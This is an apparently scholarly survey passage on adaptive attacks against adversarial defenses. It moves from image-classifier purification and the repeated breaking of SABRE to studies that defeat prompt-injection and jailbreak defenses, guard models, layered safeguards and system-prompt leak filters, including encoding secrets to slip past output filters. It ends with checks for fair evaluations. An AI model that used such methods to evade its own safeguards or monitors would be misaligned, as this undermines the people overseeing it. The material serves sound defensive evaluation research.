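They ran their attack for 100 steps, which meant evaluating about two million perturbed copies of each photograph. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for a normally trained network, and from the claimed 50.0% (50.7% in the 2019 version of the paper) to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, the same adversarially trained network with ReLU had scored 43.6%. Even if a stronger attack lowered that figure somewhat, replacing ReLU had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial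 training provides.

AutoAttack left a version of this defense with 18.50% accuracy, so an attack built for its jagged surface was far more informative than the standard set of attacks.

### Defenses with long, random loops

Diffusion purification is difficult to attack because it is both deep and random. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. The defense adds noise to the input image, removes it over many small steps, and classifies the result. Each removal step runs a large neural network and usually adds fresh randomness. Computing the exact gradient normally requires storing the internal values of every step, which can exceed a graphics card's memory.

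DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purification defense, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. That evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared the adjoint method with gradients computed directly through a simplified version of the purification process. Accuracy fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with direct gradients. PGD with EOT was also stronger than AutoAttack against these defenses.

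Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made the exact gradient affordable with a technique called checkpointing. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The backward pass then takes the steps in reverse order, recomputes one of them at a time, and applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

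$x_t$ is the image before a step and $x_{t-1}$ is the image after it. The attack takes longer, but the memory needed to store the network's internal values no longer grows with the number of steps. With exact gradients and 20 EOT draws, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.69% when the defense purified each image once, and to 42.75% when it averaged over 50 purifications.

An attacker with exact gradients must still decide how to handle the randomness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured a diffusion defense's accuracy at 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the attack and the final test used the same fixed random numbers. The best changes to an image under different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08, which EOT raised to 0.17. Yuezhang and Wei consider EOT a kind of transfer attack, because it optimizes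 against the average of many classifiers and then is tested on only one.

Yuezhang and Wei call the 23.7% the defense's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. Whether a tester should accept this depends on the threat model. An attacker who knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the draws cannot run the fixed-number attack, so the 23.7% does not refute a claim limited to that attacker. But the 59.3% comes from only one EOT attack. Yuezhang and Wei expect EOT with many more draws to do better, and Du and colleagues' lower figures on similar defenses also suggest this. A tester can usefully report both numbers and state which attacker each applies to.

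### A defense repaired three times

SABRE, a defense by Diallo and Patras, filters an image before an adversarially trained classifier labels it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted it for 2024. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense. Carlini (2024) recounts in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* how changing one line of code broke SABRE, and how one-line changes broke it again after each of two repairs. The accompanying paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), describes a third repair and a fourth break.

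| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a usable gradient | Remove BPDA | About 89% | 0% |
| First repair | Rounding had a slope of the wrong sign | Apply BPDA to the rounding | Not given | 0% |
| Second repair | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 90% | 0% |
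| Third repair | PGD's steps raised the accuracy | Step in the opposite direction | 100% | 4% |

The original filter was differentiable, as the paper stated, but the paper's evaluation code used BPDA, which replaced the filter's real slopes with those of a function that leaves the image unchanged. Removing BPDA reduced accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to below 5%. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced it to 0%. Diallo and Patras responded that they had used BPDA to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best existing attack for each image, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work.

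Their first repair rounded the pixels before filtering, a step the published paper had not described. To keep the defense differentiable, they wrote a rounding function that returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the original value, so its slope was slightly negative almost everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny negative slope moves a pixel in the wrong direction. Carlini's second attack therefore restored BPDA, which the first attack had removed.

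On MNIST this attack succeeded only 21% of the time, and the reason is genuine robustness. The repaired defense rounded each digit's pixels to 0 or 1, and the attacker could change a pixel by at most 0.3. A black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 still rounds to 0, so only gray pixels can flip. SABRE deserves no credit for this, since earlier work had found that attacks succeeded just 13% of the time against rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to the nearest tenth instead, the attack succeeded every time. (The CIFAR-10 result for this version comes from a model that Carlini trained with the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not yet released theirs.)

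The second repair changed about 300 lines and came with a trained CIFAR-10 model, but only one line mattered to the attack. That line rounded the pixels to eight levels without smoothing, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Carlini deleted it while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test. The third repair removed all the rounding, which Diallo and Patras had earlier called a necessary part of the defense. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed its direction, which worked, though he did not establish why. Diallo and Patras did not check the resulting images, despite several requests.

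The model was still easy to fool on CIFAR-10 after each repair, but each repair changed what was wrong with the gradient. Rerunning Carlini's first attack on the first repair would have made PGD step backward and produced a high accuracy figure. That figure would have been weak evidence of robustness, because the defenders had chosen the repair to stop that attack. A repaired defense therefore needs a new adaptive attack, since rerunning the old ones only confirms that the repair works as its designers intended.

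## What adaptive attacks have shown about language-model defenses

Carlini broke SABRE four times by fixing a gradient. Attackers rarely need a gradient against a language-model defense. They can write a plausible injection, see how the defended system responds and write a better one. Nasr and colleagues organized their study of twelve defenses around this cycle. They released it in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026.

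### Twelve defenses and one loop

Every attack in the study repeats four steps. It proposes candidate inputs, scores them by running them through the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates how it proposes new ones. The four types of attack carry out these steps differently.

The gradient attack is GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used on only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model sends a candidate, reads the response and its score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The session's score is the score of its best round. After 32 sessions on each test case, training adjusts the model toward whatever worked. The model also received the method section of the paper that proposed the defense.

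In the search attack, an attacking model with fixed weights rewrites earlier candidates eight at a time, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. A database keeps the best candidate for each combination of length and diversity, so that one early success does not displace other ideas. The search stops after 800 queries per test case. For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's tool calls as it worked, and shorter successful injections earned more points.

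Nasr and colleagues group the defenses by mechanism:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt that an optimizer has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to resist injections.
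- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor each add a separate detector.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

They tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office and travel tasks while encountering injected text meant to divert it. The table covers the seven that work with any model. "Static" is the benchmark's fixed injection template. All figures are attack success rates on 80 test cases.

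| Defense | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer who tested only with that template and that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate for any of these defenses, and also for a defense that did nothing.

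Spotlighting hardly slowed the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the median successful search took 14 queries with it and 13 without. It helped more on GPT-5 Mini, cutting the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try it, so some of that reduction may be real.

The eighth AgentDojo defense, MetaSecAlign, is itself a trained model. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5%. Their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

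For the other four defenses, Nasr and colleagues used the original papers' benchmarks. Most of the twelve papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every test of Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Data Sentinel is a form of known-answer detection in which a detector model must repeat a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. To defeat it, an attacker must let the detector repeat the key while still diverting the main model, for example from judging a review's sentiment to classifying it as spam or not spam. The attack's reward therefore had one term for each condition. The attack got past the detector every time, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

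That reward targets the mechanism directly. The reward used on Circuit Breakers measured only how likely the model was to start a harmful answer and how harmful a classifier rated the result. Circuit Breakers still failed every time, so the attack didn't need an objective tailored to it. The attacks on the filters were partly tailored, because the search used each detector's confidence score and verdict.

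Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defenses to early adversarial training for images, which taught classifiers to resist little beyond a fixed set of weak attacks. They say the filters fail because many successful injections read like routine workplace notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, already has this problem. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

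The study was designed to break defenses, and its results can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues chose for each defense the attack they thought most likely to work, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable between defenses. Three of the twelve defenses faced only the reinforcement-learning attack, which is enough to refute a claim but gives little evidence of how they would fare against the other attacks. The study also left out agents that choose their tool calls before reading any untrusted text, because injections would fail by design in most of the test cases. The twelve failures are therefore not an estimate of how often language-model defenses fail in general.

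### People and automated search

The human competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model and a task. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, and the search succeeded on 20 (69%).

The comparison favors people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search got a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. This comparison is also rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Still, at least one person succeeded on each of the nine scenarios where the search failed, so a failed search is weak evidence that no working injection exists.

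The competitors did this without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defense, and they learned only from watching the agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers exactly how a defense works, which should make the testers' attacks even more effective.

The defenses also differed in how hard they made each attempt, which the 100% figure doesn't show. In the MELON challenge, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on fell from 11.1% without the defense to 0.4% with it. In the Spotlighting challenge, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. MELON seems to have made the attackers work harder, even though they eventually succeeded.

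### What knowing the mechanism adds

MELON also offers a direct measure of how much an attacker gains from understanding a defense. It runs the agent twice on the same material, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize the material. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the material and flags an injection.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full information about MELON's paper and implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time, a gain of about 15 of the 80 test cases.

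An uninformed attack had already broken MELON, so the extra knowledge wasn't needed to refute the claim. It would matter more against a defense that an uninformed search could not break. The uninformed search could also see how the defended agent responded, so the 19-point gain measures only what knowledge adds to that feedback.

Knowledge of the defense can add more to an attack's success when the comparison attack has had no contact with that defense. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for two of the eight defenses they tested: a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a paraphraser, which rewords incoming text to disrupt any optimized string in it. The table compares strings optimized against the undefended agent with strings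 optimized for the defense.

| Defense | Agent | Strings built for no defense | Strings built for this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

The gains range from 26 to 52 points. Part of each gain comes from access to the defense during the search and part from the choice of attack, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

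### Eight defenses with matched attacks

Zhan and colleagues tailored an attack to how each defense works. All their attacks add an optimized string to the injected instruction, and the attacker has white-box access to the agent and the defense.

For the two detectors, one a small trained classifier and the other a prompted language model, the string had to divert the agent and also look harmless. Zhan and colleagues added the two goals together, with a weight $w$ to balance them:

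$$L = w\,L_{\text{agent}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. The combined loss works only if the agent and the detector split text into tokens the same way. Otherwise the attack alternates between the two goals, one step at a time. The weighted sum worked well here, despite the drawback described earlier. The trained classifier had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

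The perplexity filter caught 65% of the near-gibberish strings that GCG produces, so Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds readable text one token at a time. The filter caught 1% of those strings. They used two strings against the paraphraser. The first diverts the agent, and the second makes the paraphraser return the first one intact.

They attacked the remaining four defenses by running ordinary GCG through the defended agent. Three of these defenses change the prompt by warning the model, marking off the tool's output, or repeating the user's request. The fourth fine-tunes the model on injections it had already resisted.

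Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time on 100 test cases. Without any defense, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Those injections contained no optimized string, so the comparison doesn't show that the defenses made the agents more vulnerable. It suggests that the low rates measured with the defenses in place, such as 12% for the fine-tuned Vicuna model, came from weak attacks.

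The string built for a defense was usually the most effective one against it. Its advantage was large against the perplexity filter, the paraphraser and the three defenses that had looked strongest on the Vicuna agent. Testing these five only with strings built for other defenses would have made them look better than they were.

The attacks could still be improved, because the strings targeted only the first of the two steps needed to steal data. The agent must look up the data and then send it to the attacker. After the first step succeeded, the Vicuna agent went on to the second step an average of 75% of the time, compared with 81% for plain injections on the undefended agent. Both agents use small models, and Zhan and colleagues did not test defenses in combination.

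### JBShield and its replacement

The attack on JBShield described earlier got past its detector and obtained a harmful answer on 47 of 100 requests. JBShield's second part adjusts the model's activations when it detects signs of harm or of a jailbreak. *Revisiting JBShield* reports a 30.7% success rate with that part active, but this excludes requests for which the search found no candidate. With those included, the attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests.

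The detector's thresholds depend on a small set of example prompts, so the researchers tested whether an unlucky choice of examples had caused the weakness. They recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind and ran a new attack on each version. The attack defeated each version on between 38 and 59 requests, so a different calibration would not have fixed the weakness.

They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint $\mathbf{f}(x)$ of the prompt $x$. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, which the model can be expected to refuse:

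$$d_{\pm}(x)=\sqrt{(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol\mu_{\pm})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\pm}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol\mu_{\pm})},\qquad M(x)=\min\big(d_+(x),\,d_-(x)\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu_+$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the mean and covariance of the harmless fingerprints, and $\boldsymbol\mu_-$ and $\Sigma_-$ those of the harmful ones. The distance gives more weight to deviations in measurements that normally vary little. RTV flags a prompt when $M(x)$ is above a threshold, meaning that the prompt resembles neither group.

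RTV caught all 164 prompts built to defeat JBShield. The researchers also attacked RTV itself, with full white-box access. An attack that suppressed refusal at one layer succeeded on 4% of requests, and one that suppressed it at two layers succeeded on 7%. The two-layer attack took, on average, 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

Unlike many defenders, these researchers aimed at the component that had held. There are still reasons to be careful with the 7%. The loss they give for the single-layer attack is

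$$-\cos(r_{18},h_{18})+\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2(x)+\epsilon}$$

where $r_{18}$ is the refusal direction at layer 18 and $h_{18}$ the model's activation there. They describe the second term as pulling the prompt toward the harmless group. But the term shrinks as the distance grows, so a search that minimized this loss, as their earlier attacks did with theirs, would push the prompt away. The code may use the correct sign. Of the five values they tried for $\lambda$, though, the smallest worked best, which is what one would expect if the term was not helping.

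The attacks also used only the distance to the harmless group. RTV passes prompts that resemble ordinary harmful ones as well, but neither attack exploited this. Both attacks are versions of GCG, so they could fail for the same reasons.

An existing attack, PAIR, may be a greater threat to RTV than either of these. PAIR uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a request in natural language. RTV missed 21 of the 50 PAIR prompts in the comparison, an accuracy of 58%. JBShield's detector reached 77% on PAIR and also did better than RTV on two other standard attacks. All these results come from one model, Llama 3 8B.

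### Attacking each layer of a stack

Companies often place several safeguards around a model, hoping each will catch what the others miss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and 100 harmful requests. They attacked each safeguard by targeting the quantity it computes.

The main attack is a genetic search that combines sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and adds the harmful request. Because the sentences are fluent, the search never produces the gibberish that a likelihood filter is meant to catch. If a safeguard takes little compute, the search checks every candidate against it. The search ranks candidates that pass above those that are blocked, but it keeps the blocked ones in the population, where they can still contribute to later prompts. If a safeguard changes how the model generates text, the search optimizes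 the changed model's output.

In a second attack, a language model reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack evaluated a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The table gives success rates over three runs of each attack.

| Safeguard | What it computes or does | Genetic search | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | How improbable the prompt's text is | 72% | 24% |
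| Token-anomaly statistic | How odd the tokens look on the surface | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Signs of harm in the activations | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | The same, closer to the input | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Makes the model readier to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | A vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Whether prompt and response look harmful | 3% | 19% |

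Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the genetic search, though some of them look excellent in other tests. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with an optimized suffix but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 attacked ones.

The results on the guard model are this study's best evidence for using different kinds of attack. A tester who ran only the genetic search would have reported that 3% of attacks got through. The rewriting model got through 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many evaluations, so its advantage can't have come from running more of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the guard flagged the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewriting model made the request look harmless. Of the 300 attempts, the rewriting model alone succeeded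 on 55 and the genetic search alone on 6.

The usual case for stacking assumes that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each lets through 30%. If their failures are independent, 9% gets past both, but with a correlation of 0.6 it is about 22%.

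The correlation is difficult to measure because an attacker writes different prompts for different safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Excluding the guard, they found correlations between safeguards of 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the genetic search on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than that, so the experiment gives no evidence that any two share a weakness of their own.

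They also ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their correlation was exactly 1.

The only way to learn how a stack of safeguards behaves is to attack the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with the six safeguards other than the guard. They predicted that 47% of requests would get through, counting only those that had gotten past all six safeguards separately. The assembled stack let through 57%. The best safeguard alone had let through 65%, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

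With the guard included, the genetic search succeeded 2% of the time, and on the more cautious Llama 2 it never succeeded in 300 attempts. These good results depend mostly on the guard. The rewriting model had done best against the guard, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report its results only for single safeguards, not for the full stack, where the guard matters most.

The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 8 for the undefended Vicuna. Adding up the members' separate refusals would have predicted 60. On a second set of harmless requests it refused 398 of 400, so it would be of little use however well it resists attack.

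### Defenses that held

Some defenses check an agent's actions instead of trying to recognize hostile text. Progent places an ordinary program between the agent and its tools, and the program checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. Persuasive text cannot change how the program applies the rules, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading what the tools return.

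Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. Progent cut the success rate of the standard injection from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. They also handwrote an adaptive template that presents the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

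| Task suite | No defense, standard injection | Progent, standard injection | Progent, adaptive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is substantial and varied little between runs. It is consistent with the Progent developers' own adaptive tests on GPT-4o, in which attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. The workspace suite can't be used to compare the defended and undefended models, because no injection worked there even without a defense.

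The 2.6% is harder to interpret. The adaptive template did worse than the standard injection, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect its gentler wording made the agent less likely to comply. They did not run the template on the undefended agent, so we cannot tell how often it would have worked without Progent.

The template targeted the model that writes the rules, which is sensible because that is the part that text can influence. Narisetty and colleagues did not attack the rule check itself. An attacker could do that by reaching the malicious goal using only tool calls that the rules already allow, and they name this as the next experiment. They also did not run an optimized attack such as GCG. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

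CaMeL, another defense outside the model, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before any tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers recorded no successful injections within their threat model, with 77% of tasks still solved under attack. The developers also attacked the checks they relied on and demonstrated two ways for information to leak past them indirectly.

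In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and tested nine setups, eight of which had defenses against leaks. One defense was an output filter that blocks any response containing a piece of the hidden instructions. The attacker was a language model that sent ten prompts per round, kept the five that leaked the most and rewrote them.

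Defenses that relied on the model to protect itself worked at first, then failed suddenly. Warnings in the instructions failed after 49 rounds, delimiters after 84, a ranking of instructions by priority after 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt after 277. Nothing leaked through the output filter, whether it was used alone or with all the other defenses. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would add up to 30,000.

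The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program look for nearly the same text. The scorer counts a leak only if the response contains a secret, the assistant's name, or a run of seven or more words from the instructions. The filter blocks responses that contain such text. If the model encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would let the response through and the scorer would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding can evade both.

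The overlap also disabled the attack, because every attempt scored zero and the attacker couldn't tell which prompts to keep. It could have found a prompt that produced an encoded leak and discarded it. Elsewhere in the study, Deep and colleagues describe attacks that inferred information about a secret from how the model refused, though the model never stated the secret. An output filter can't stop this kind of leak, and the study's scorer can't detect it.

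Output filtering is still a sound precaution against verbatim leaks, since a text comparison finds a match however the prompt is worded. But none of those thousands of attempts used an attack built to get past the comparison. Such an attack would ask for the secret in a changed form, and its scorer would have to decode the response before checking for the secret. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, leave encoded leaks to future research.

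## Checking that a failed attack was a fair test

Deep and colleagues' attack on the output filter had no feedback to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that the filter works. An attack can fail because the model resists it or because somebody ran it badly, and the success rate alone can't distinguish the two. Carlini and colleagues warn that such mistakes are hard to catch because people who have just built a defense tend to believe it works. A tester can catch many of them by checking whether results fall in an order known in advance.

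### Results that should come in a known order

A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack. If a one-step attack leaves a classifier with 40% accuracy and PGD, which takes many steps, leaves it with 60%, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should rise at nearly every step, and if it swings up and down, a smaller step size may help.

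White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can do anything an outsider can. When a gradient-free search or a transferred example does better, the usual explanation is gradient masking. The comparison has to be made photograph by photograph, because overall success rates can hide the problem. If PGD and a random search each succeed on 500 of 1,000 photographs, but 200 of the random search's successes are photographs on which PGD failed, PGD is missing many adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advise looking for what those photographs have in common.

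This check is less useful for language models. Gradient attacks on text are unreliable even against undefended models, so if a prompt-writing attack beats GCG, that isn't evidence that the defense is hiding its gradients. Such a result does show that a white-box evaluation of a language model needs more than gradient attacks.

An attack's success rate should also rise with the permitted change, since a larger limit allows every image that a smaller one does. With no limit it should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the dog with a truck. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing by the time every pixel value can move by 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any photograph into the same plain gray square. If accuracy instead levels off at 30% as the limit grows, the attack is failing. The attack is also failing if it leaves accuracy higher than it was on unaltered photographs,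 as PGD did on the third repair of SABRE, since the attacker can always leave a photograph unchanged.

Random sampling should find no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the permitted region around an image. Sampling is such a poor way to search 3,072 dimensions that finding even a few new adversarial examples is strong evidence that the main attack is flawed, but the tester learns very little from finding none.

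### Whether the search had finished

An attack that stops too early also makes a model look robust. The standard check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate changes. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also recommend trying different step sizes and at least ten random starting points.

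A flat curve can mean that an attack has finished or that it is stuck. If rounding has made the gradient zero, PGD will do no better after 10,000 steps than after ten. Doubling the steps can show that a search was too short, but the tester needs the other checks to learn whether the search was making progress.

### Positive controls

A failed attack means little if the attack doesn't work. Running it on a model it ought to defeat is a way to check. Similarly, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs a sample known to contain it, to confirm that the test can detect the virus.

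The obvious comparison for a failed attack is the same model without its defense. Some defenses come with other changes, such as an extra layer that restores accuracy lost elsewhere. For these, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the parts meant to provide security and attacking again. If the model still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably interfering with the attack. For a defense that uses randomness, the tester can fix the random choices, confirm that the attack succeeds, then gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall. If a defense has a setting that is supposed to make attacks harder, turning it down should make the model vulnerable.

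Success on an undefended model shows that the code runs, but a new attack also has to get past a defense. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying the attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model with a deliberately planted weakness. The most informative choice is a broken defense of the same kind as the one being tested. For example, a tester with a new attack on detectors could first try it on the logit-based detector from "The Odds are Odd".

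Language-model evaluations often don't check that an attack works without the defense. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack template even when undefended. An attack may also fail because the agent is too weak to do what the attacker wants. To rule that out, a tester can put the malicious task in the user's own request. If the agent still can't complete it, the case should not count as a success for the defense.

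An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, since the attacker can always use the static prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and found this pattern. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and attacks that revised their prompts over many rounds accounted for most of the remaining successes. When the adaptive attack does worse than the static one, as in the test of Progent, it is probably weak, and the static figure is the better estimate.

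None of these checks is decisive. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect some useless defenses to pass all of it.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

The checks so far compare one attack with another. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) instead defines six indicators that a program can compute to detect problems within a single gradient attack, and matches each one to a remedy.

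| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
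| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute that the attack used, but not the defended model | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For incomplete optimization, they track the best loss found so far, $\hat L$, where lower is better for the attacker. After $n$ steps, they compute how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$:

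$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

They set $k$ to 10 and the threshold to 1%. Suppose the loss starts at 5, falls to 1.2 after 90 steps, and reaches 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps contributed 0.2 of a total improvement of 4, or 5%, so the indicator triggers and the attack should run longer.

Silent success was a common programming error. The PGD programs in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even when only an earlier image had fooled the model. Each time this happened, it raised the tested model's measured robustness.

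Pintor and colleagues reran the original evaluations of seven defenses on 100 test examples each, then applied the remedies that the indicators called for.

| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Numerically unstable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Jagged loss, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
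| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, discarded successes | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | Very small gradients, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack built on the undefended network | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

Most of these defenses were included because earlier work had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, so the table shows that the indicators can detect known faults. There is less evidence about how often sound attacks trigger false alarms. No indicator triggered on two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

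The k-Winners-Take-All result is encouraging because two indicators stayed on after the repairs, a sign that the 9% accuracy was still too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced this defense's accuracy to almost zero with an attack that used ten times as many random samples per step.

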